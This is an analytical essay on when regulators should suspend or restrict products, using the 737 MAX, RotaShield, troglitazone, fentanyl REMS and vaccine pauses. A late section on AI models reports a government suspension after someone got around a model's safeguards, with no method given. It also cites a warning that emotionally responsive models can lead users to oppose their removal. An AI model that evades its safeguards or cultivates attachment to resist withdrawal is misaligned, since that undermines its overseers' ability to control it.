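The day after the second crash, AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, pointed out that the MAX had made 19,017 US departures in 2018, through November, without any "events". That record limits how high the risk per flight could plausibly have been. If the risk per flight is r, the chance of n flights without a crash is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so any risk above 3/n would have produced at least one crash at least 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the upper limit on the risk, which they call the rule of three.

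For 19,017 flights without a fatal crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is 158 per million flights, about 800 times the usual rate. The US record was therefore compatible with an extremely dangerous aircraft. To bring the limit down to the usual 0.2 per million, the MAX would have needed 15 million flights without a fatal crash, which would take 50 years at 25,000 flights a month.

Boeing's 2026 edition implies that the MAX had made about 7 million more flights by the end of 2025 without losing another aircraft. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its loss rate over those flights at about 0.4 per million. That is far below the earlier rate of 7 per million, but the true rate could still be twice the average.

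### Why repeated looks need a stricter limit

Vaccine researchers check the records every week or month, because waiting for a fixed number of doses before running a single test would expose more people to any harm. If they apply the usual 5% limit to every test, a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each one, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows as they repeat the test. With 20 independent tests, it would be 64%. The true figure is lower because weekly tests overlap, each including all the earlier data, but it is still well above 5%.

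Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the method that US vaccine monitors adopted. At each look, researchers compare c, the number of events so far, with μ, the number they would expect from a harmless vaccine. If c is larger, they calculate a score:

score = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The score measures how much better a raised risk fits the data than the normal risk does. Before they start, the researchers set a limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period. For a single test on a large sample, the limit would be about 1.35. It rises to 2.85 if they plan to keep looking until a harmless vaccine would have produced one event, and to 3.95 if they plan to continue until it would have produced 100.

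The same formula works for aircraft. The MAX scored 2.5 after its first crash, just under the limit of 2.85, and 5.2 after its second, which is above even the limit for 1,000 expected events. An analyst using this method would have raised the alarm on 10 March 2019 and not before. (The limit doesn't correct for the number of types under watch, so the analyst would still have had to allow for that.)

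Kulldorff and Silva also studied the effect of ignoring alarms based on only one or two events, which lets researchers set a lower threshold for later alarms. In one of their examples, where a vaccine doubles the risk, requiring three events instead of one made detection slightly faster on average and raised the chance of detecting the problem from 92.1% to 93.6%. They suggest a minimum of three to six events. This is sensible for side effects such as fevers, but it would have made regulators wait for a third 737 MAX crash before grounding the aircraft.

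A strict limit protects only against chance. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of how the US system began, describes a trial run on old data about whooping cough vaccines. The researchers expected the older vaccine to cause more seizures than its replacement, as earlier studies had shown. The trial run showed the opposite, probably because clinics had become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. More data of the same kind would not have corrected this error.

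### RotaShield, 1999

The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and at the time it hospitalised about 50,000 American children a year and killed at least 20. In the trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the FDA put the condition on the label and health officials watched for it.

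By 7 July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given rotavirus vaccine. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, US infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance within a week of a dose. Only 12 of the 15 reported cases had begun that soon, so a simple count showed no excess.

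There were two reasons to worry anyway. First, doctors report only some of the cases they see. CDC later estimated that they had reported about half, which would mean about 24 cases in all. Second, 11 of the 12 reported infants fell ill on the third, fourth or fifth day after a dose. If illness had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of at least 11 cases falling within some three-day stretch would have been about 1 in 300. Doctors may be quicker to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, but that wouldn't explain why none of these infants fell ill on the first two days.

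CDC also looked at data from two states. The FDA had required the manufacturer to fund a safety study at Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in northern California, and CDC asked for the early results. Infants there were 5.7 times as likely to develop the condition in the week after a dose, but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota, which was taking part in a new CDC study, found a similar rate in the week after vaccination, based on three cases. CDC admitted that none of its evidence was conclusive, but it was concerned because all three sources agreed.

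On 16 July 1999, 210 days after the first report, CDC recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November. The manufacturer stopped distributing it at about the same time. The recommendation wasn't an order, and following it would do unusually little harm, because in most of the country the rotavirus season was still four to six months away. CDC also expected better data within months. Because c was small, a weak signal was enough to satisfy the rule p × h > c.

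The better data confirmed the signal. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes a study of 429 infants with intussusception, which found the risk 37 times as high three to seven days after the first dose. A second study, of 463,277 children, found it 30 times as high. Both confidence intervals were wide, extending past 100, but their lower bounds of about 9 and 13 were still far above 1. The increase amounted to one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. An advisory committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine on 22 October, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

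The pause was easier to justify than the permanent withdrawal. At one extra case per 10,000 infants, vaccinating all of the roughly four million babies born in the United States each year with RotaShield would have caused about 400 bowel obstructions annually. Most infants recover from these with prompt treatment, as all 15 in the first reports did. In trials the vaccine had prevented 70 to 90% of severe rotavirus illness, so it might have kept tens of thousands of children out of hospital.

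Nobody has established how RotaShield caused the obstruction, so a regulator that had insisted on a proven mechanism in 1999 would still be unable to suspend it. CDC suggested in 2004 that the vaccine virus might thicken the bowel wall and swell nearby lymph nodes, as rotavirus itself does. But *Incidence and risk factors for intussusception among children in northern Israel* notes that studies had found no link between natural rotavirus infection and the condition.

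### How many crashes is a mechanism worth?

The Poisson calculation gives the chance of the crashes if the aircraft is sound. A regulator needs the chance that the aircraft is unsound given the crashes, which also depends on how likely a defect was before them. Jim Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, told The Gazette in March 2019 that new aircraft and major redesigns are almost never free of problems. Few of those problems are deadly, though, so suppose that 1% of new types have a defect that raises the rate of fatal crashes twentyfold, from 0.2 to 4 per million flights.

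Bayes' rule combines this starting point with the evidence. It works with odds, so a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is a defect ÷ chance of the evidence if there isn't).

In 150,000 flights, a sound aircraft type would average 0.03 crashes and a defective one 0.6. The chance of exactly one crash is 2.9% for the sound type and 33% for the defective one, or 11.3 times as high. One crash therefore raises the probability that the type is defective from 1% to about 10%. Now suppose engineers had already found a plausible way for the aircraft to crash, and this had raised the starting probability to 20%.

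| Crashes in 150,000 flights | Probability of a defect, no known mechanism | Probability of a defect, plausible mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 1 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 70% | 98% |

In this example, a plausible mechanism multiplies the odds of a defect by about 25, and each additional crash multiplies them by 20, so one crash with a mechanism is slightly stronger evidence than two crashes without one. If the regulator's threshold for suspension is a 10% probability of a defect, the mechanism is enough even before anyone has been hurt.

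Understanding the mechanism can replace more cases as evidence when the suspected harm is a common illness. If a medicine doubles the risk of an illness, each extra case only doubles the odds that the medicine is to blame, and the same mechanism provides as much evidence as between four and five cases. If the medicine raises the risk by 43%, as the 2007 analysis of rosiglitazone found for heart attacks, the mechanism provides as much evidence as about nine cases. Regulators of medicines therefore have more to gain from understanding the biology than regulators of aircraft do from understanding a crash, though the biology is usually harder to understand.

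The factor of 25 is generous, however. It means that engineers are 25 times as likely to come up with such a mechanism when there is a defect as when there isn't. After a crash, investigators look hard for an explanation and often find a plausible one. If they would find one 90% of the time for a defective aircraft and 30% of the time for a sound one, finding one only triples the odds of a defect. One crash would then raise the probability of a defect to about 26% instead of 74%.

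A proposed mechanism deserves more weight if it has passed a test it could have failed. The Lion Air flight recorder could have shown that MCAS was inactive, but it showed that the system had activated. The antibodies could have neutralised omicron in the laboratory, but they did not. Even a tested mechanism may not predict what happens to patients, as sotrovimab's apparent success in England suggests.

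### The case for waiting

A regulator that knows why a product fails can suspend less of it. Airbus had traced the A320's fault to particular equipment, so unaffected aircraft could keep flying. If the FAA had known in January 2013 exactly what was wrong with the 787's batteries, it might also have found a narrower remedy. When a regulator has evidence of a problem but doesn't know the cause, it usually has to suspend everything that might be affected.

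The need to find the cause is usually a better reason to investigate during a suspension than to delay one. Delay is easier to justify when the evidence can come only from continued use, but even then researchers may need that use to continue in only part of the market. The main studies of RotaShield drew on infants who had already received the vaccine, so CDC lost little evidence by stopping new vaccinations.

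Knowing how a product can fail can also reassure people too much. The day after the MAX grounding, Cranky Flier argued that it was unnecessary because better maintenance, a correct response by the pilots or different automation could each have saved the Lion Air flight, and nobody yet knew why the Ethiopian one had crashed. But most accidents could have been prevented in several ways, and Axios had reported on the day of the grounding that investigators were already checking whether MCAS had caused both crashes. Because a known mechanism could bring down any MAX, a second crash soon after take-off was much more worrying than it would otherwise have been.

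Not knowing why a product failed becomes a problem later, when its maker wants the suspension lifted. Boeing got the 787 flying again without explaining its battery fires, by enclosing the battery in a steel box that would contain them. A vaccine's side effects can't be contained this way, so the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines had to show in large trials that their products didn't carry RotaShield's risk of intussusception. By the rule of three, ruling out one extra case in 10,000 takes at least 30,000 vaccinated infants, and more in practice because some cases occur by chance. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that later monitoring found both vaccines do cause the condition, but in only one or two infants per 100,000. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports an eight-year gap between RotaShield's withdrawal and its successors.

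## What can a regulator order short of full suspension?

Short of full suspension, a regulator can warn users, require tests or inspections, limit who may use a product or where, cap how much of it a company makes or operates, or suspend only some of its uses. These measures are less disruptive than full suspension, but many of them work only if doctors, drivers or pilots follow instructions.

| Measure | Example | What could continue | Who had to comply |
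|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Boxed warning on the asthma drug montelukast, March 2020 | All prescribing | Doctors and patients |
| Monitoring or inspection | Liver tests for the diabetes drug troglitazone, from late 1997 | Prescribing with regular tests | Doctors and patients |
| Limit on users or places | Certification for fast-acting fentanyl, December 2011 | Prescribing to patients already used to opioids | Doctors, pharmacists and patients |
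| Limit on production or fleet size | Cap on 737 MAX production, January 2024 | All flights, and up to 38 new jets a month | Boeing |
| Partial suspension | Grounding of MAX 9s with door plugs, January 2024 | Flights by all other MAXs | Airlines |

The order of severity is only rough, because a warning can be as disruptive as a suspension for people who follow it. On 30 June 2016 NHTSA urged the owners of about 313,000 older Hondas and Acuras not to drive them until a dealer had replaced their Takata air bag inflators. In laboratory tests, up to half of these inflators had exploded when the air bag deployed. Owners who followed the warning lost the use of their cars until the repair, but they were free to ignore it and keep driving.

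A "park outside" warning is less restrictive than a suspension. In July 2021, NHTSA told owners of about 51,000 electric Chevrolet Bolts to park away from buildings because their batteries could catch fire. Two Bolts had burned even after GM's repair for the problem. Parking outside doesn't prevent a fire, but it makes one much less likely to kill people sleeping indoors.

### Caps on production and fleets

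On 24 January 2024, 19 days after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet, the FAA barred Boeing from expanding MAX production beyond 38 a month. The cap limited the number of new aircraft that might have factory defects and gave Boeing a reason to improve its factories, but it didn't affect aircraft already flying. The cap had little effect on Boeing at first, because investigations and a strike kept production well below 38 a month in 2024, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

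The FAA raised the cap on 737 MAX production to 42 a month in October 2025, after inspectors reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). It approved 47 a month in May 2026, after what AviationPros calls a "capstone review". Boeing wants to reach 52 next (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). But Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that slow wing production has made even 47 hard to sustain. In November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could speed up production or deliver jets from a new assembly line, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

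The FAA also eased its inspections gradually. Since 29 September 2025, it has again let Boeing certify some new MAXs and 787s as safe to fly in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors certify them in the other weeks (FAA, 2025).

California's DMV limited Cruise's fleet even faster. On 18 August 2023, the day after a fire engine and a driverless Cruise taxi collided and the taxi's passenger was hurt, the DMV had the company halve its active fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Fortune (2023) called this an order, but the DMV said it had "requested" the cut, and Cruise agreed (Fox Business, *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*). The limit was to last until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise made its cars safer. Forty-five days later, one of the remaining cars dragged a pedestrian, which led to the suspension of Cruise's permits.

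### When is a restriction enough?

The rule p × h > c compares full suspension with doing nothing. To include a restriction, let m be the share of the harm it removes and r its weekly cost. The expected weekly loss under the restriction is then r plus the harm that remains, p × h × (1 − m). Full suspension costs c. It is therefore better than the restriction only when

p × h × (1 − m) > c − r.

The invented product from the first section has h at $500 million a week, c at $50 million and a 15% chance of a defect, so taking no action costs $75 million a week on average. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 million a week.

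| Share of harm removed (m) | Expected harm that remains | Total weekly cost of restricting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $7.5 million | $17.5 million | Restrict |
| 70% | $22.5 million | $32.5 million | Restrict |
| 47% | About $40 million | About $50 million | Either |
| 30% | $52.5 million | $62.5 million | Suspend |
| 10% | $67.5 million | $77.5 million | Suspend |

The choice depends only on whether the restriction removes more than 47% of the harm. A restriction that removes 10% is worse than doing nothing.

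The break-even point rises as the evidence of a defect gets stronger. If the regulator were certain of the defect, the restriction would have to remove more than 92% of the harm to be better than suspension. A restriction that is sensible when a defect is only suspected can therefore be inadequate once engineers have confirmed it. The FAA was in roughly that position in November 2018, when it knew the MAX had a defect but relied on pilots to follow a checklist.

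For a rule that users have to follow, m is roughly the share of people who comply multiplied by the share of harm that compliance prevents. If 60% of patients take a test that prevents half of the injuries among those tested, m is 30%. Halving a fleet has a more predictable effect. It removes about half of the harm if the remaining cars are as risky as those withdrawn and drive as much as before, but it can't remove much more.

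### Did doctors do the liver tests?

Troglitazone is the best-studied failure. From December 1997 the FDA's label called for six liver tests in the first year of treatment, then eight from July 1998 and 12 by the spring of 1999. Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001) summarises a study of what doctors did. The share of patients tested before starting the drug rose from 15% to 44.6%. But even under the strictest rule, only a third had a test after one month and 13% after five months. Fewer than 5% had all the required tests.

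Other studies found similar results. *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone* (Cluxton, Li and colleagues, 2005) found that testing before treatment in Ohio's public insurance programme for people on low incomes peaked at about 26%, then fell to 18% around the time rosiglitazone was launched. *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003) found full compliance with continuing tests for 6% of troglitazone patients and 54% of rosiglitazone patients at a veterans' hospital. The difference may be because rosiglitazone's label specified fewer tests.

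Perfect compliance might not have helped much either. *Troglitazone-induced liver failure* (Graham, Green and colleagues, 2003) examined 89 cases of acute liver failure. In 19 of them, the patient had gone from a normal liver to irreversible damage within a month, and the researchers concluded that most of the others had probably done so too. A monthly test could easily miss damage that develops so fast. Even if we generously assume that monthly tests would have prevented half of the cases among tested patients, testing a third of patients gives an m of only about 17%.

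### Restricted distribution

The FDA can make such precautions binding through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that can require doctors, pharmacists and patients to meet conditions before a patient gets a drug. Compliance has been better under some of these programmes. Bosentan and ambrisentan, which treat high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, both once required monthly liver tests. Feldman, Mahesri and colleagues (2024) found in *Removing the FDA’s Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement* that over 70% of patients had a test before starting either drug and about 60% had one before their first refill.

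In March 2011 the FDA stopped requiring liver tests for patients taking ambrisentan, which had turned out to be safer for the liver. Testing before the first refill fell by 26 percentage points, while testing among patients taking bosentan did not fall significantly. The requirement had probably increased testing, though doctors may also have stopped testing because they had learned that ambrisentan was safer.

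Even a strict programme doesn't ensure that patients get every required test. Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues (2015) found in *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing* that 29% of bosentan patients had tests for fewer than half of their prescriptions. The study used insurance records, which miss some tests, so true compliance was probably somewhat higher.

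The programme for fast-acting fentanyl did far worse. These lozenges, tablets and sprays treat sudden cancer pain in people who already take opioids around the clock. Anyone else who takes them can stop breathing. From 2012 doctors, pharmacists and patients had to certify that they understood this, and nearly 90% of doctors surveyed answered correctly when asked about it. But insurance records analysed for the fourth annual report showed that 51% of patients hadn't been taking enough opioids beforehand to use fentanyl safely.

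*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, by Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, assesses the programme using nearly 5,000 pages of FDA documents. The manufacturers, who ran the programme, used their monitoring system to report on prescribing. They reported no prescriptions to unsuitable patients and removed no doctors for inappropriate prescribing. The FDA had accepted a pass mark of 65% for the surveys but set no numerical target for reducing harm. After five years, the agency concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal".

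### Warnings and recalls

Boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent warnings, have had mixed effects. After the agency required one in March 2020 saying that montelukast might cause psychiatric problems, the number of asthma patients starting the drug fell by nearly 30%. Total use was only about 5% lower two years later (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*). Many existing patients had presumably taken it without trouble, so staying on it may have been reasonable.

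Some warnings appear to have had almost no effect. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain conditions or took certain other drugs. Worst Pills, Best Pills News reported that such patients made up 60% of cisapride users in one state programme before a stronger boxed warning in June 1998, and 58% in the year after it.

Prescriptions can also fall for reasons other than a warning. Earlier research had found fewer prescriptions for fluoroquinolone antibiotics after FDA warnings. But *Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings* (Jia, Flory and colleagues, 2026) compared prescribing trends for fluoroquinolones and similar antibiotics that had no new warning, and found no significant difference. Hospitals were trying to reduce antibiotic use in general.

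A warning that does change behaviour can be harmful if it is mistaken. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that use of the stop-smoking drug varenicline fell by 38% in Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, after the FDA warned of psychiatric effects. The FDA removed its boxed warning in 2016, after a large trial had mostly allayed the concern. Some smokers who avoided the drug will have kept smoking, and their illnesses should be counted in r.

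Owners comply with a vehicle recall by bringing the car in. In the US, they typically do so for between two-thirds and three-quarters of recalled cars within about 18 months. Because the repairs happen gradually, average coverage is lower than the final figure. If repairs reach 70% after 18 months at an even pace, the average share of repaired cars over that period is only 35%. The urgent warning about Honda and Acura air bags eventually reached most owners, but about 8,200 of the cars were still unrepaired in February 2023, more than six years later.

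### Starting small

One reason to start with a restriction is speed. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet within a day of the fire engine collision, whereas the later suspension of its permits took 22 days. A company can accept a limit without conceding that its product is unsafe, and is less likely to challenge it in court. Users keep most of the product's benefits, and the regulator can loosen the limit in steps, as the FAA has done with Boeing's production cap.

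But a restriction can also give a regulator a reason to delay stronger action. In March 1999, after reports of 28 deaths from liver failure, an FDA panel voted 8 to 4 that troglitazone's benefits outweighed its risks when patients took it with other diabetes drugs, according to *Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now*. The FDA increased the number of tests again and left the drug on sale for another year. It later counted nine more deaths from liver failure that were possibly or probably related to troglitazone. By the summer of 1999 rosiglitazone was available as a substitute, and the FDA had little reason to think that m was high.

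The European regulators who rejected restrictions on rosiglitazone in 2010 had at least checked whether doctors were following the existing ones. Whether a regulator should try a restriction before suspending depends largely on how soon it can make such a check. In the invented example, a restriction that removes 90% of the harm saves $32.5 million a week compared with suspension, while one that removes 10% loses $27.5 million a week. If the regulator can find out within ten weeks which of these it has imposed, trying the restriction risks $275 million and may save much more. If finding out takes four years, the possible loss is $5.7 billion.

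A regulator can limit that loss by deciding at the start how it will measure compliance and how low compliance must fall before it suspends the product. The FDA could probably have used insurance records to detect the failure of the fentanyl programme in its first year or two, but it didn't ask for them until it had reviewed the third annual report.

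## What does a suspension cost, and do the costs delay it?

A suspension can cost companies money, deprive users of something they need, and push them towards a more dangerous substitute. Company losses appear in published accounts. The harm to users is harder to measure, but it can include deaths. It is also hard to tell whether these losses and harms delay suspensions, because officials rarely give them as a reason for waiting.

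### Boeing and the airlines

In January 2020, ten months into the grounding of the 737 MAX, Fortune (2020) reported that it would cost Boeing more than $18 billion in all. About $8 billion of that was compensation for airlines and other customers, and most of the rest was higher production costs. Boeing delivered 380 commercial aircraft in 2019, down from 806 the year before, and went from a profit of $10.5 billion to a loss of $636 million (Boeing, 2020).

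The grounding cost American Airlines, which had 24 MAXs, at least $540 million in pretax income in 2019 (Schlangenstein, 2020, *American Settles With Boeing for Massive Income Hit*). The airline cancelled 9,475 flights in the third quarter alone (Travel Weekly, *Despite Max grounding Q3 profits up for AA Southwest*). Southwest Airlines, with 34 MAXs, estimated that the grounding cut its 2019 operating income by $828 million, though it still made a profit. Boeing agreed to compensate both airlines, so adding their losses to its $18 billion would count some of the same money twice.

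Boeing's costs come to about $265 million a week, assuming the grounding ended in mid-2020, as people then expected. Before the grounding, 346 people had died in MAX crashes in about 280,000 flights. At 25,000 flights a month, that rate means about seven deaths a week, or $70 million a week at $10 million per life. Under the rule p × h > c, with h at $70 million and c at $265 million, the FAA should have left the MAX flying even if it was certain of the defect.

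The cost of replacing the parked aircraft is a better starting point for estimating c than Boeing's bill. Compensation only moves money from one company to another, and when a passenger switches airlines, the fare one airline loses goes to the other. Boeing would also have had to pay for the redesign if the MAX had kept flying. If airlines could have rented similar jets for $400,000 a month each, replacing all 387 MAXs would have cost about $36 million a week, half the value of the lives at risk. The true cost was higher because airlines couldn't have found that many spare jets. But the suspension may also have prevented losses, since a third crash might have frightened many people away from flying altogether.

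### When the substitute is more dangerous

Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a 600-mile drive carries a risk of about 7.5 in a million, compared with about 7 in a million for a flight on the MAX before the grounding. By these figures, someone who drove 600 miles to avoid a MAX was no safer, although the actual risk of the drive may be lower because long-distance highways are less dangerous than the average road. The grounding made passengers safer because most of them could take another aircraft, and airliners in general crashed far less often than the MAX had.

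The best-known estimate of deaths from a substitute concerns people who drove because they were afraid to fly, not because aircraft were grounded. Many Americans avoided flying for months after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) compared the number of fatal road crashes in each of the next 12 months with the average for the same month over the previous five years. He added nine crashes a month to that average because the 2001 figures were already slightly above it before the attacks. He found 1,505 extra fatal crashes, which he converted into 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

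Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe the dispute that followed. Gigerenzer had reported no tests of statistical significance. Su and colleagues ran some in 2009 and pointed out that US driving normally grew by about 2.9% a year, as much as it had grown in late 2001. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* made the more basic objection that Gigerenzer's design couldn't test his hypothesis, because national totals don't show whether the people who gave up flying were the ones who died on the road.

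In *9/11, Act II*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied with figures for each state. In the last months of 2001, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per person, compared with a usual rise of 9.9 miles. Deaths rose where driving rose, whether or not the state was near New York. This is a good answer to the stress explanation, but the analysis ended with 2001, and about four-fifths of the extra crashes in Gigerenzer's estimate happened in 2002. Some people probably died because they drove instead of flying, but the figure of 1,595 is much less certain.

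The harm also depends on which substitutes people have. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid trains in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more cycling. They estimated 214 extra cyclist casualties, most of them presumably injuries, and found no increase in car casualties.

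### Did pausing vaccines put people off?

Pausing a vaccine might also make people distrust other vaccines, or distrust the same one after it returns. In March 2021 many European countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, most for about a week, after reports of blood clots. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared how much vaccination changed over 15 weeks in 19 countries that paused and nine that didn't, allowing for differences in vaccine supply.

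The pause was associated with a fall of 0.52 percentage points in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. This small fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study can't rule out a substantial loss of confidence. People in the nine other countries also heard the news about clots, which would make the effect of a pause look smaller than it was.

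*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites an Italian study which found that the suspension led some people to switch from AstraZeneca's vaccine to Pfizer's, especially in regions where people searched online more often for side effects. Where another vaccine is available, losing confidence in one may do little harm to public health.

Evidence from the United States is mixed. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* used two large surveys to study the Johnson & Johnson pause of April 2021. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and during the pause, then levelled off. It concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. But in the survey behind *Stemming the tide of distrust*, 23% of unvaccinated people said the pause had strongly influenced them. They also distrusted Covid-19 vaccines more, though some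 may have done so before the pause.

Jain and Lorgelly conclude that regulators should be wary of skipping a justified pause merely to protect public confidence. That seems right, at least for short pauses that officials explain well. Their study excluded Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine, so it provides little evidence about longer suspensions.

### Switching off an AI model

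On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

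Most customers could switch to another model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.8, stayed available. The order also didn't affect other companies' models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days earlier, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Some of the disruption outlasted the suspension, because Fable 5 came back by 1 July with usage limits and a new filter that may block harmless requests (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*).

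Security teams lost more, because they had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software before attackers could. Anthropic had just extended access to more than 150 organisations, and the European Commission had only recently gained access to the models. More than 100 technology executives wrote to the government, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that broad restrictions could slow repairs and push staff towards less visible workarounds. These complaints and predictions don't measure losses, and nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because Mythos was unavailable.

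Anthropic also argued that other public models could find the same simple flaws that someone had used Fable to find. If so, defenders and attackers could both use those models instead, so the suspension harmed defenders less than the executives feared and also did less to hinder attackers.

In August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. This was a product decision, not an emergency suspension, but it shows how users react when a familiar model disappears. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported.

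*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% mentioned depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. One user called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many objected above all to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts that used the protest's hashtag, so they can't show how most users felt. But some of the losses may have been serious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

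| Users | What could take over at once | What they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Most Fable 5 customers | Opus 4.8 or another company's model | Some performance, for up to 19 days |
| Security teams using Mythos 5 | Other models, at least for simple flaws | Time to find harder flaws before attackers did |
| People who used GPT-4o for work | GPT-5, often after reworking their instructions | Methods they had built around one model |
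| People attached to GPT-4o | Nothing they accepted as equivalent | A companion or source of support |

Users' attachment to a harmful model could make it especially hard to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If a regulator wanted to suspend a model because users had become too dependent on it, that dependence would also make the suspension more disruptive.

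### Do these costs delay action?

In the cases described so far, officials almost never said they were waiting because a suspension would cost a company too much. The closest documented example comes from the inspector general's audit of NHTSA, which listed the wish to keep good relations with manufacturers as one cause of delay. Concern for users is better documented, as in the gradual wind-down of phenformin and the US decision to keep rosiglitazone on sale.

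Any other effect of cost on the timing of suspensions has to be inferred. The FAA grounded six 787s within hours of a second battery failure but let the MAX fly for months after the Lion Air crash, when a grounding would have disrupted some of the largest US airlines. This difference is consistent with cost delaying action, but the FAA also believed that pilots could handle the MAX's fault. The eventual $18 billion cost can't have deterred the FAA, because even in April 2019 it expected Boeing's fix within weeks.

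Cost did not delay the order to Anthropic either, which came within days of Fable's public release. The Commerce Department may not have realised that its ban on foreign users would shut out American customers too. OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o is clearer evidence that users' losses can influence a decision, but OpenAI was a company trying to keep its customers, and a regulator might have kept to its decision.

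Some critics believe that officials suspend products too readily because the public blames them for visible deaths. Gigerenzer's work offers a reason: people fear events that kill many at once more than events that kill as many over a longer period. Hardly anyone would trace a few extra road deaths to a grounding that led people to drive instead.

The AstraZeneca pauses are a poor example of needless caution, although they seem to support these critics. By 10 March 2021, European authorities had 30 reports of clots among about five million vaccinated people, which the EMA said was no more than in the general population. The World Health Organization advised countries to carry on vaccinating. Yet by 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Officials may well have feared being the only ones still vaccinating if more people died.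 But the danger was real, and from April, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study restricted the vaccine for younger people.

Both pressures could affect the same agency at different times. Before a disaster, the cost of a suspension is certain, but the deaths it might prevent are only predicted. After a disaster, everyone can see that people have died. The FAA's handling of the MAX fits this pattern, though the evidence against the aircraft was also stronger after the second crash.

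### Making suspensions cheaper

Companies and regulators can prepare for a suspension so that it does less harm. Spare capacity helps most when the usual substitute is dangerous. Gigerenzer suggests that good public transport was one reason Spaniards didn't turn to their cars in 2004. Airlines can't keep hundreds of spare jets, but they can warn passengers early. By October 2019, American Airlines had taken the MAX out of its timetable until mid-January, which gave people time to make other plans.

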